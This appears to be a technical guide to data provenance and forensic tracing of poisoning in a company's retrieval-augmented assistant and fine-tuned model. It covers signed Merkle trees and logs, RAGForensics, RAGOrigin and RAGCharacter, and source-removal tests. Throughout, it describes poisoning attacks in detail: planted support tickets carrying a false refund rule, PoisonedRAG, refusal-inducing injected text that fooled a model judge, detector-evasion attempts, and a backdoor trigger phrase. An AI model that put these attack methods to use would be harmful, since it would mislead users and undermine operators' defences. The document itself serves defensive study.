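The example company has 4,000,000 chunks, so a list of their hashes takes up 128 MB. An auditor needs the whole signed list to check one chunk against it, but with a Merkle tree she needs less than a kilobyte of data.

The program computes a hash, called a leaf, for each chunk. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. The company signs the root. In the formulas below, ‖ means that the program joins two values before hashing them.

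```
leaf   = SHA-256( chunk identifier ‖ hash of text ‖ hash of record )
parent = SHA-256( left hash ‖ right hash )

                root
              /      \
          h12          h34
         /   \        /   \
       h1     h2    h3     h4
```

To check chunk 3 in this small tree, the auditor computes h3 from the chunk and its record and asks the company for h4 and h12. She hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, then hashes h12 with h34 to get a root. If it differs from the signed root, either someone has altered the chunk or the company has given her the wrong hashes.

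She needs one hash from each level below the root. For *n* chunks, that is log₂ *n*, rounded up:

log₂ 4,000,000 ≈ 21.93, so she needs 22 hashes

22 × 32 bytes = 704 bytes

The tree also avoids VAMP's problem with batch sizes, because a program can check each item separately. When an employee edits a page, the program recomputes only the hashes above the changed chunks.

An ordinary Merkle tree can't show that a record is absent. But if the company sorts the leaves by identifier, it can show that two neighbouring leaves have nothing between them. It could use this to show that a new training set contains nothing from ticket 48213.

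In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) used a Merkle tree to protect the labels of about 9,600 street recordings used to train a model to recognise vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings. The 48 were about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on larger datasets.

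In Dahme's defence, each leaf combines a recording's identifier, its label, and hashes of the sound file and of the data computed from it, so changing one label changes the root. Before loading any data, the training program compares the root with the signed one and stops if they differ. Lineage records may have to last a decade or more, and quantum computers might one day forge today's common signatures, so Dahme signs with a method designed to resist quantum computers. The paper gives no running times or storage requirements for the defence.

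Dahme's comparison of controls shows that measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would expose the changed labels. This test is simpler than cryptographic protection and would work even if someone had changed the labels before the company signed anything. Dahme still concludes that only cryptographic protections are reliable against these attacks.

### Append-only logs

Suppose an administrator with access to the signing key wants to hide ticket 48213. He removes it from the March records, rebuilds the tree, sets the computer's clock back to 4 March and signs the new root. The new root then has a valid signature with the expected date.

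A transparency log is designed to expose this kind of change. It is an append-only Merkle tree of entries, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the current root. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can use a small number of hashes to check that the log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order.

This works only if someone outside the administrator's control keeps the earlier roots. The example company could send its root to an outside auditor every night, which would take 32 bytes a night, or about 12 KB a year. If the administrator deleted the ticket's entry in May, the log would no longer match the root the auditor received on 4 March. He could still change a new entry before that night's root was sent, so a company that expects insider attacks should send roots more often.

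A company can also record its signatures in a public log. *model-signing 1.1.1* describes a tool that records each signing event in Sigstore's append-only log and checks for the event during verification. The owner of a key can search such a log for signatures it never made, which would suggest that someone had stolen the key. The company needs to publish only hashes and signing details, not the documents. But outsiders can see when a company signs and under what name, so signing as a service is better than signing as a named employee.

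None of this restores deleted data, so if the auditor finds a mismatch, the company needs a backup that the administrator couldn't reach. It can use the signed root to confirm that the backup is genuine.

### Attestations and trusted hardware

The program that cuts the tickets into chunks needs to sign an attestation, a statement that a given step turned given inputs into given outputs. Without it, the separate signed roots for the tickets and the chunks don't show that the chunks came from the tickets. The values below are invented.

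```
step:       chunking, version 3.2
input:      items of 4 March, root 51ab...
output:     chunks of 4 March, root c07e...
previous:   attestation of ticket sync, hash 88d1...
finished:   4 March, 03:05
signed by:  chunking service
```

The line for the previous attestation links the steps into a chain. If someone swaps the items after the sync, the next step's input root won't match the output root in the sync's attestation. Software companies use a similar method called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), in which the system that builds a program signs a list of everything that went into it. Google (2023) suggested extending SLSA to machine learning because a signature on a finished model doesn't give users everything they may want to know about it.

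An attestation can still be false if an attacker controls the computer that signs it. A trusted execution environment reduces this risk. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory the computer's operator can't normally read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the operator can't extract.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combined attestations, trusted hardware and a transparency log. They work for Intel, which makes the processors they used. For each processing step, their system works as follows:

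1. It hashes the incoming data, models and settings, and compares them with known good values in the log.
2. It runs the step inside the protected area.
3. It hashes the output and creates an attestation that includes the hashes of the input attestations.
4. It signs the attestation with a key generated in the protected area and adds it to the log.

A customer's software can then check the signatures and hashes, confirm that the expected program ran on genuine hardware, and follow the chain back as far as the customer wants. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest using an existing tool, in-toto, to check that only the expected parties carried out the steps and that they did so in the right order.

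The Atlas paper reports preliminary tests on fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a second model that reorders search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and storing the results of earlier checks reduced verification time by up to 50%. The paper doesn't give running times for individual cases. It cites another team that measured an overhead of less than 10% when fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 in protected hardware.

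Attestation is harder for larger models because they train on graphics processors, where Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge it is still a problem. They also assume that the log's operator is honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. To limit the overhead, they suggest full checks at the most important steps and lighter ones in between.

### Proofs of training

A contractor may refuse to show its training data to a customer, and the customer may not trust the contractor's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets the contractor show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used.

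*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning. Before training, the contractor publishes the dataset's Merkle root, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules. For each training step, its software proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the change to the model followed the rules, then combines these proofs into one. To keep the work manageable, the method covers only LoRA add-ons and replaces some calculations with approximations. Perplexity on test data was 2.2% to 3.0% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

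On a server with several graphics processors, proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a small add-on and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and checking it took 0.18 seconds. At those rates, proving the example company's 1,000 steps would take 4 hours 40 minutes with the smaller add-on and 8 hours 40 minutes with the larger. Either time would be acceptable for a monthly job.

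These figures need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model, so readers can't tell what size of model the times apply to. They also report passes of 10,000 steps, but a pass over their largest dataset, which has 200,000 examples, would take only 3,125 steps in batches of 64.

The proof would still be valid if the company's 50,000 examples included the false refund rule. The method can enforce quotas, such as a limit on medical examples, so the company could limit examples written by outsiders. But a 1% quota would still allow up to 500 of them, and it would work only if the record correctly identified who wrote each example.

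### How widely developers use these methods

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source's exact version, origin and hashes, along with token counts and every preprocessing step. It also advises engineers to sign checkpoints and verify them before reusing them.

Signing tools have focused on finished models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes three levels of maturity for model signing, the first of which treats a model as a single signed file. Google (2025) presented a library for signing very large models and described support for datasets as future work. A company that wants to sign its training data may therefore have to build part of the system itself.

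In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that research designs had moved from editable logs to records protected by hashes, Merkle trees and append-only storage. Few of the studies tested their designs over long periods in working systems.

Two studies in the review suggest why. One examined 85 open-source projects that use tools for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions, and found that developers mostly logged ordinary technical information such as training metrics. The other covered 53,925 projects and found that developers adopted simple experiment trackers much more readily than tools that required them to restructure their work.

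The review's two screeners often disagreed about which studies to include. Their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a different 44 studies.

### Blockchains and ordinary signed logs

A blockchain is an append-only log that several parties copy and extend under shared rules. Some researchers prefer a blockchain to a log with a single operator, and Stokes and colleagues included this kind of ledger in VAMP. They argue that a ledger preserves the order in which people publish their data, whereas a signature's date depends on the signer's clock or a trusted timestamp service. This is a good reason not to rely on signatures alone, but an ordinary transparency log also preserves the order.

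A better argument for a blockchain is that the operator of an ordinary log could show one version to an auditor and another to a customer, each with a valid signature. Atlas does not protect against this, because its designers assume an honest operator. On a blockchain, the auditor and the customer can compare the operator's version with copies that other parties hold. Users of an ordinary log can get similar protection if several independent organisations sign each root and compare what they receive.

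Blockchains have drawbacks. Several parties have to run the software and agree on changes to it, entries may take longer to become final, and public blockchains usually charge for each entry. An entry that should never have been recorded is also much harder to remove. If one company runs all the computers on a private blockchain, it can rewrite every copy, so the blockchain offers little advantage over an ordinary database.

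Many designs reduce these costs by putting only a Merkle root on the blockchain. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system that does this for datasets, code, settings and model weights. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest storing hashes and signatures on a ledger, relationships in a database and large files in ordinary storage. Dahme allows the root to be stored in a public log, a blockchain or the version-control system Git, but the owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history unless other people have copies.

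For the example company, an ordinary log and an outside auditor would be enough. A blockchain makes more sense for several hospitals that train a model together and can't agree on who should run the log.

### False data with a valid signature

Even if the example company had used all of these protections from the start, its assistant would still have been telling customers on 20 May that they could have a full refund at any time. On 4 March, the connector would have fetched ticket 48213, hashed it and signed an attestation. The chunking program would have done the same, and the auditor would have received the root that night. On 20 May, every signature would have been valid and every hash would have matched.

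A signature shows that data hasn't changed since signing, but not that it was true or harmless when the company collected it. VAMP, which Stokes and colleagues present as a way to prevent poisoning, can prevent only poisoning that happens after the dataset's creator has signed. Dahme's defence has the same limit. The people who might change labels in that study include a dishonest labelling company, which could do so before the first signature.

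The signed record is still useful because it reliably shows when and where the text entered. Investigators can rely on the entry showing that the ticket connector fetched the text at 02:11 on 4 March from customer account 7731. Nobody can later change the date or put an innocent employee's name in the author field without causing a mismatch. This also matters if the record becomes legal evidence.

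The same checks can distinguish an attack through the ticket form from one inside the company. If an insider had written the false passage directly into the search index on 10 April, the chunk would not be in any tree that the chunking program had signed, and the investigators would know to check who had access to the index. This works only if the company builds its trees from the chunking program's output. If it instead hashed everything in the index each night, the next tree would include the insider's passage.

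A signed timestamp shows when data was signed, not when it was written. If the company signed only the finished training set on 1 April, an insider could have changed the tickets at any point in March and the signature would still match. The connector should therefore sign each item immediately after fetching it.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

The company may have to erase some of the personal data in its event log. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. An attacker could use this right to remove evidence. The law has exceptions, including one for legal claims, but the company has to know about the attack before it can rely on them.

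The usual solution is to store only a hash of the personal data in the log. When the company deletes the data, the leaf's hash stays in the Merkle tree, so the company can still prove that other chunks belong to the set.

Someone can recover short or predictable data from its hash by guessing. If account numbers have four digits, there are only 10,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. A regulator may therefore treat the hash as personal data too.

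To prevent anyone from guessing an item's text from its hash, the program can add a long random number, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. The company stores the salt with the text and deletes both together. At 16 bytes each, salts for 1,000,000 items take 16 MB. Identical texts then have different hashes, so the company needs a separate, erasable set of ordinary hashes to find duplicates. After deleting the text and salt, the company can no longer prove what the text was, even if an employee finds a saved copy of the text.

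Other methods erase a different part of the record:

| Method | What the company deletes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the entry | The key for that entry | A forgotten copy of the key, or a future way to break the encryption, makes the text readable again |
| Replace names with random codes | The row that links the code to the person | The time or wording of an entry may still identify the person |
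| Start a new log each month | Whole months after a fixed period | Evidence about everyone else disappears too |

Random codes suit the example company best for the author field. If account 7731 appears in the log as a random code, the company can delete the link to the customer and still see that one account opened all 30 tickets. If it starts a new log each month, it could keep the March log for six months and after that keep only the log's final root. The investigators would then have had everything they needed on 20 May, but if the report had come in October, the March log would already have been deleted.

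If the company erases a person's examples and retrains the model, the old proof of training does not cover the new model. Akgül and colleagues note that the trainer must then update or withdraw the proof. They propose replaying only the affected training steps without the erased examples, but they report no test of this.

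## Tracing a wrong answer to the retrieved text behind it

The example company's signed records show who supplied each of its 1,000,000 items and when. On 20 May, its investigators have one user complaint and need to know which records to open. This is manageable in a RAG system because the model reads only a few chunks before it answers. If the company logged which chunks the model read, the investigators can start with five chunks instead of 4,000,000.

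### Saving the evidence

The investigators first find the answer in the company's log, since a user may misremember what the assistant told her. The entry could look like this, with invented details:

```
answer 88204   20 May, 09:14
question:   Can I get a refund if I've lost my receipt?
reply:      Yes. You can get a full refund at any time,
            without proof of purchase.
chunks:     five identifiers, in the order retrieved
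index:      snapshot of 1 May + log entries up to 1,337,402
search:     embedding model version, number of chunks, filters
model:      fine-tuned 1 May, instructions version 14, settings
```

They copy this entry to separate storage, take a snapshot of the index, and keep the model version that gave the answer. They also suspend any sync or retention job that could delete the chunks. If an outside supplier hosts the model, they should run their tests before the supplier replaces that version.

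A log entry with a short question, a short reply and five identifiers takes about 2,000 bytes. At 10,000 questions a day, the log grows by 20 MB a day, or 7.3 GB a year. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, recommend also logging the complete prompt and each chunk's position in it. This takes more storage, but investigators can then rerun the model on the exact prompt without reassembling it.

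### Replaying the answer

With the evidence safe, the investigators can work backwards from the answer:

1. Give the same model the saved prompt several times. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one replay proves little.
2. Ask the question again without any chunks. If the wrong answer comes back, the cause may be in the model itself.
3. Give the model each chunk alone, then the full prompt without the suspicious chunks.
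4. Open the provenance record of each chunk that produces the wrong answer, and follow it to the source revision and the author.

The third step includes two tests, removing one chunk at a time and testing each chunk alone, because either test can miss an attack. If four chunks contain the same false rule and one is removed, the model can still read the rule in the other three. Testing each chunk alone finds all four, but it can miss a falsehood split between two chunks that are harmless separately.

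Investigators should blank out the suspect text in the saved prompt, not in the index. Cui and Liu point out that editing a chunk in the index can change its embedding and its place in the search results. The wrong answer might then disappear because the model received different chunks, even if the suspect text hadn't caused it.

### RAGForensics

Deleting the five retrieved chunks may not be enough, because the next search can return other bad copies that ranked just below them. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed RAGForensics to keep searching until no bad copies are left. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the company's documents, but not to the inner workings of the model or the search engine.

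RAGForensics retrieves the *K* texts closest to the question, where *K* is the number the assistant normally uses. It then gives a language model the question, the wrong answer and one text at a time. The model outputs a short explanation, followed by "yes" if the text is meant to induce that answer or "no" if it isn't. RAGForensics sets aside every text labeled "yes" and retrieves again, stopping once it has found *K* texts labeled "no".

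Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three question sets with three attacks, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. Two of the attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker joins two pieces of text. The first resembles the expected question, so that the search finds it, and the second leads the model to the false answer. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones.

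Asking the assistant's own model which texts it had used is simpler, but this method missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts. When the attacker had inserted a direct instruction instead, it was about as accurate as RAGForensics and sometimes slightly better.

The researchers also tested RAGForensics against attempts to evade it. In one test, they added a sentence to each poisoned text claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer. In another, they inserted the correct answer itself. Accuracy remained above 96% in both tests.

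### RAGOrigin

The same group soon found attacks that RAGForensics could not handle and designed a successor, RAGOrigin (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025, *Who Taught the Lie?*). RAGOrigin measures three properties of every candidate text and compares the results, instead of using a model to judge each one.

RAGOrigin first decides how many texts to examine. It ranks the whole index by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of *K*. It gives the model the first group and the question, and a second model judges whether the reply matches the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then does the same with the next group. It stops after group *i* when

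number of groups that reproduced the wrong answer = *i* / 2

Suppose *K* is 5 and the five highest-ranked texts are all poisoned. The first group reproduces the wrong answer and the second doesn't, so RAGOrigin stops after two groups and examines ten texts. With more poisoned texts, it continues further down the ranking. If no group reproduced the wrong answer, the equation would never hold, so a working system also needs a maximum number of groups.

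Each text *u* in these groups then receives three scores. Here *q* is the question, with *n* tokens, and *r* is the wrong answer, with *m* tokens:

```
Embedding similarity:   ES(u) = similarity( E(q), E(u) )
Semantic correlation:   SC(u) = (1/n) Σ log P( q_j | u, earlier tokens of q )
Generation influence:   GC(u) = (1/m) Σ log P( r_j | u, q, earlier tokens of r )
```

E(*q*) and E(*u*) are the embeddings the search step already uses. P is the probability a small language model assigns to the next token. SC is higher when a text is about the same subject as the question, because the text makes the question's words easier for the model to predict. GC is higher when a text supports the wrong answer, because the model then assigns that answer a higher probability. An average of −0.5 means a typical probability of about 61% per token, and −2.9 means about 6%.

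The three scores use different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one. It subtracts the average for all the examined texts and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The responsibility score is the average of the three standardised values:

RS(*u*) = [ z(ES) + z(SC) + z(GC) ] / 3

Finally, RAGOrigin uses *k*-means clustering to split the texts into two clusters so that the scores within each are as close together as possible. It labels the cluster with the higher average score as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a threshold or guess how many texts the attacker added.

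### Six texts worked through the scoring

As a small example separate from the company's tickets, suppose *K* is 3 and a user asks about refunds without a receipt. Texts A, B and C state the same false refund rule in different words. D is the genuine refund policy, E explains how to return a parcel and F covers repairs. The first group, A to C, reproduces the false answer and the second, D to F, doesn't, so RAGOrigin examines these six texts. All the raw scores are invented.

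| Text | ES | SC | GC | z(ES) | z(SC) | z(GC) | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| B | 0.90 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.88 | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.86 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −0.30 | 0.52 | −1.17 | −0.32 |
| E | 0.83 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −1.19 | −1.31 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| F | 0.83 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −1.19 | −1.31 | −0.99 | −1.16 |

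The average GC is −1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.11, so text A's standardised value is (−0.5 + 1.6) / 1.11 = 0.99. Its responsibility score is (1.49 + 1.31 + 0.99) / 3 = 1.26.

The genuine policy (D) ranks above the false text C on semantic correlation alone, because D is clearly about refunds. But D makes the false answer much less likely, which lowers its overall score. The clustering puts A, B and C in one group, with an average of 0.86, and D, E and F in another, with an average of −0.86.

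### How well RAGOrigin worked

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets. Five were standard question collections with 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts each, one combined three of these for a total of 16.7 million texts, and one contained open-ended questions. They used fifteen attacks: nine published attacks, three designed to evade RAGOrigin and three that were more advanced. In the standard tests, they added five poisoned texts for each question and collected 100 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset.

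Five of the published attacks cause a specific false answer, and four make the assistant refuse to answer. The difference mattered greatly for RAGForensics, as the results for Natural Questions, a collection based on Google searches, make clear:

| | False answers: RAGForensics | False answers: RAGOrigin | Refusals: RAGForensics | Refusals: RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts classified correctly | 97–98% | 98–100% | 29–45% | 100% |
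| Harmless texts flagged | 4–5% | 0–3% | 0–2% | 0–1% |
| Poisoned texts missed | 0–1% | 0% | 61–80% | 0% |

In one refusal attack, the poisoned text repeated the question and told the model to reply only that it couldn't provide false or misleading information. The model that RAGForensics used as a judge labelled the text harmless, treating it as a standard disclaimer. RAGOrigin, which doesn't rely on a model's verdict, flagged the text because it measurably made the refusal more likely.

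The researchers compared RAGOrigin with eight other methods. A search for texts with unusually high perplexity missed every poisoned text on the Natural Questions dataset, because many of them were fluent English. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general methods for estimating which part of a prompt influenced an answer, correctly classified at most 76% and 69% of texts, respectively.

Each of the three scores was at least 89% accurate by itself on Natural Questions. Examining enough texts mattered more. When the analysis covered only the five retrieved texts, it missed as many as 80% of the poisoned ones in one attack. The clustering always makes two groups, so if all five texts are poisoned, some end up in the "harmless" group.

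RAGOrigin took about two seconds per wrong answer on a server with eight graphics processors. The fee for the outside language model was at most $0.0004, excluding the cost of the server.

The researchers tried to evade RAGOrigin by appending one of three things to each poisoned text: a harmless passage, a poisoned passage meant for another question, or a string of characters chosen to lower SC and GC. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found all the poisoned texts and flagged at most 4% of the harmless ones. Another attack required two texts. One correctly named who ran Apple in 2024 but gave a false name for 2026, and the other contained an instruction to answer only for 2026. RAGOrigin classified at least 96% of texts correctly in this attack.

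RAGOrigin's designers created these evasion attempts themselves, and an attacker with more time or a different idea may do better. RAGForensics had passed both of the tests its designers ran before other researchers defeated it with refusal attacks.

### Finding the exact passage

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin identify whole texts, so if an attacker adds one false sentence to a long, useful wiki page, deleting the chunk also deletes the good information around it. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, searches within the chunk. It blanks out whole chunks in the saved prompt, then sentences, then phrases, and asks the question again each time. When blanking out a phrase stops the wrong answer, it keeps halving the phrase to find the shortest part that has this effect. By default, it tests no more than five chunks, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round.

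Cui and Liu scored each system from 0 to 1 on how much the text it marked overlapped with the text the attacker had added. On Natural Questions with four open models, RAGCharacter scored 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the attack. RAGForensics scored 0.36 to 0.72 and RAGOrigin scored 0.38 to 0.82 after Cui and Liu adapted them to mark passages. The original versions scored far lower, but they were designed to flag whole texts.

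RAGCharacter can fail on repeated text because it runs at most three rounds and hides one passage in each. If four retrieved chunks contain the same false rule, one copy is still visible after the third round, and the model may still give the wrong answer. Its tests also used short answers, such as the name of a city, which are easier to locate in a text than a paraphrased refund rule.

The assistant's model affects how often there is a false answer to trace. In Cui and Liu's tests, Google's Gemma gave the planted answer in 51% to 95% of cases. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so in 3% to 10% and usually declined to answer. Declining is safer than repeating the planted answer, but an attacker who only wants to make the assistant useless still succeeds.

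Other methods estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists TracLLM, which handles long prompts, and AttnTrace, which needs less computation because it uses the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier words. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its attention.

### When the log or the old index is missing

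Many companies won't have a complete answer log when the first complaint arrives. They can still investigate, but each gap in the log makes the result less certain.

| Missing evidence | What investigators can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of retrieved chunks | Rebuild that day's index from a snapshot and the event log, then repeat the search | Changed search settings may return different chunks |
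| Old index | Search the current index | The guilty chunk may be gone |
| Exact question or answer | Use the user's description | A vague description matches many texts |
| Model version | Run the tests on another model | It may react differently to the same text |
| Log and old index | Search backups and source histories for the answer's wording | The search is slow and misses paraphrases |

RAGOrigin doesn't need the list of retrieved chunks. Zhang and colleagues tested it under several of these conditions. In one test, they added ten relevant texts for each question after the assistant had given the wrong answer, so the database no longer matched the one the user had searched. In others, they reworded the user's question or the reported answer. RAGOrigin still classified at least 98% of texts correctly in each test. The small model that computes SC and GC doesn't have to be the assistant's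 own model, and even one with 0.5 billion parameters gave at least 97% accuracy.

In all of these tests, the poisoned texts were still in the database. If a full sync has already removed them, scoring the remaining texts cannot identify them. RAGOrigin might still divide the remaining texts into two clusters and label some clean ones as poisoned. Investigators who have only the current index should check that some group of texts still reproduces the wrong answer before they trust the clustering.

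### False reports, model errors and outdated pages

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for text that supports the answer a user complained about, without checking whether that answer is false. RAGForensics instructs its judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, because a model might otherwise rely on its own knowledge or refuse to discuss harmful text.

A dishonest user could exploit either method by reporting a correct answer as wrong. If a customer complains that the assistant demanded a receipt, the method could trace the answer to the genuine refund policy and flag that policy for removal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person review the result. At the example company, someone should confirm that the reported answer is in the log and ask the staff responsible for refunds whether it is wrong.

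An honest user can report an error that poisoning didn't cause, because language models also make mistakes that don't come from retrieved text. The test without chunks is designed to find these cases. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 wrong answers from each of the five main datasets without adding any poison, and the test correctly identified 97% of them as unrelated to an attack.

RAGForensics proposes a different check, which is to remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer, RAGForensics rules out an attack. This works only if it has found enough of the poisoned texts. In the refusal attacks it missed most of them, so the check could mistake an attack for the model's own error.

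The test without chunks could also mislead the example company because the examples it used to fine-tune the model on 1 May may include the false refund rule. If the model repeats the rule without any chunks, the attacker's text may have reached it through training. The investigators should repeat their chunk tests on the base model, which was not trained on the company's data.

Outdated pages are the hardest to tell apart from poisoned texts. Suppose the company did give refunds without receipts until last year, and nobody deleted the old policy. The page closely matches the question and makes the wrong answer more likely, so it could receive the same high scores as a poisoned text. The model wouldn't give the old rule as its answer without the page, so the test without chunks would also suggest an attack.

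The two cases differ in provenance. The company should correct a policy that a member of the refunds team wrote three years ago, but it should investigate thirty tickets that came from one outside account in a single week. The tracing methods can identify the text that led to an answer, but only the company's records show who supplied it and when.

RAGOrigin also relies on poisoned texts standing out from harmless ones. Text meant to produce a particular answer to a particular question usually does stand out, because the search has to find it and the model has to follow it. An attacker who only wants to make the assistant unreliable could cause many different wrong answers, and neither system covers this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin only on single questions, not on conversations in which an earlier reply may influence a later one.

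### The report of 20 May

The log entry for answer 88204 lists five chunks. Three come from the false tickets, the fourth from the wiki page where the employee pasted the text, and the fifth from a wiki page about packing items for return. The company's search uses at most three ticket chunks per answer so that tickets don't crowd out other sources.

The investigators replay the saved prompt on the May model and get the false answer again. They then test the chunks on the base model:

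| Chunks given to the base model | Answer about refunds without a receipt |
|---|---|
| All five | Full refund at any time |
| All except the first ticket chunk | Full refund at any time |
| Any one ticket chunk alone | Full refund at any time |
| The refund wiki chunk alone | Full refund at any time |
| The packing chunk alone | No information found |

Removing one ticket chunk changes nothing, because three copies of the rule remain. With only the packing chunk, the false answer disappears. The investigators can now open the five records:

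| Chunk | Source revision | Author | Created | Fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket 48213, version 1 | Customer account 7731 | 3 March, 14:12 | 4 March, 02:11 |
| 2 | Ticket 48377, version 1 | Customer account 7731 | 5 March, 16:40 | 6 March, 02:12 |
| 3 | Ticket 48590, version 1 | Customer account 7731 | 8 March, 11:05 | 9 March, 02:14 |
| 4 | Wiki page 3120, revision 9 | Support employee | 12 March, 10:25 | 13 March, 02:31 |
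| 5 | Wiki page 1874, revision 4 | Returns team employee | 6 November, 09:30 | 7 November, 02:28 |

The original tickets are gone, but the company's stored copies match the signed hashes from March. All three tickets came from one outside account within a week, which would be unusual for a customer with an ordinary refund problem.

The dates and the shared wording suggest that the employee copied the rule in the fourth chunk from a ticket, so an investigator should ask her about it as a witness. The chunk's record alone makes it look like an internal confirmation of the rule, which could lead the investigator to conclude that the policy was genuine or that she had invented it. The fifth record gives no reason to suspect anyone, and the packing instructions can stay.

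The investigators also run RAGOrigin, because the limit of three ticket chunks may have kept other copies out of the logged answer. The index contains 31 chunks with the false rule, one from each of the 30 tickets and one from the wiki page. If these rank highest, they fill six groups of five, and the last one falls in the seventh group. If one false chunk is enough to produce the wrong answer, the first seven groups reproduce it and the next seven don't, so RAGOrigin stops after 14 groups and scores 70 chunks. If the clustering separates the false chunks correctly, RAGOrigin flags all 31, including 27 that were not in the logged answer.

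The company still doesn't know who was using account 7731. The ticket system may have the account's registration address, payment details or login records, and the investigators should save these immediately, before another retention rule deletes them.

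## Tracing a trained model's behaviour to its training data

The investigators have found the false refund rule in the search index, but the model may have learned it too. They ask the May model the user's question without giving it any chunks, and it still promises a full refund at any time without proof of purchase. The base model doesn't, so the rule must also have reached the May model through fine-tuning.

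With retrieval, the investigators could start from the five chunks the model had read. They have no such list for training, because all 50,000 examples adjusted the same weights and the investigators can't use the training log to rule any out. Specialists in digital forensics use the term dependency explosion for this problem, in which every input could have contributed to the output. To find the examples that caused an answer, the investigators must estimate the effect of data items by experiment or calculation, which is called attribution.

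### Why testing single examples fails

An investigator might have to trace a backdoor like the one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). An attacker alters some of the training examples so that a small model learns to accept a user's wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, whenever the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

To find which training example caused a behaviour, one could remove each example in turn, retrain the model and repeat the query. If one run takes an hour, doing this for 50,000 examples takes 5.7 years. It would probably also find nothing because the other poisoned copies would remain each time, as with the ticket chunks.

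Training a model on only the suspicious examples can also mislead investigators, because the model may behave normally even when the examples are poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor at all. The same examples can plant it reliably when an attacker mixes them with clean examples of the same task and format. The researchers saw this in language models and in an image classifier. They explain it with a toy model in which the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour, and the clean examples make the trigger stand out.

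### Removing one source at a time

Provenance lets investigators test examples in groups. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed the following procedure at IBM:

1. Group the untrusted training data by a provenance field, such as the account or device that supplied it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
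3. Test both models on data known to be good. If leaving out the group makes the model more accurate, discard the group.
4. Repeat with the next group.

The method assumes that the provenance records are genuine, that the chosen field separates good data from bad, and that the attacker doesn't control every source. It needs about one extra training run per source, whereas an earlier method needed at least one per data point.

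The researchers tried the procedure on support vector machines, which are much simpler than neural networks. In one test, ten honest devices and two dishonest ones supplied the data, and the false data lowered accuracy by about 20%. The procedure began to help once the researchers had 120 trusted examples. With 280, it worked almost as well as removing all the false data and nothing else. When half of the devices were dishonest, it didn't help if each device supplied 100 data points, though it helped somewhat in tests with fewer points per device. In one test with only 10% dishonest devices, the model did slightly worse than it would have with no defence, because the procedure threw out good data.

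Without trusted data, a company can hold back half of each source's examples for testing, but a dishonest source then supplies some of the test examples too. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the false examples from training lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the false examples in the test half now counted as errors. Removing the source from both halves raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. Doing so requires provenance, because otherwise nobody knows which test examples came from the same source.

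The example company's investigators would have to compare how likely each model is to give the false refund answer, rather than overall accuracy, because one false rule about refunds hardly affects accuracy. If 400 accounts contributed to the training set, the investigators would need about 400 runs.

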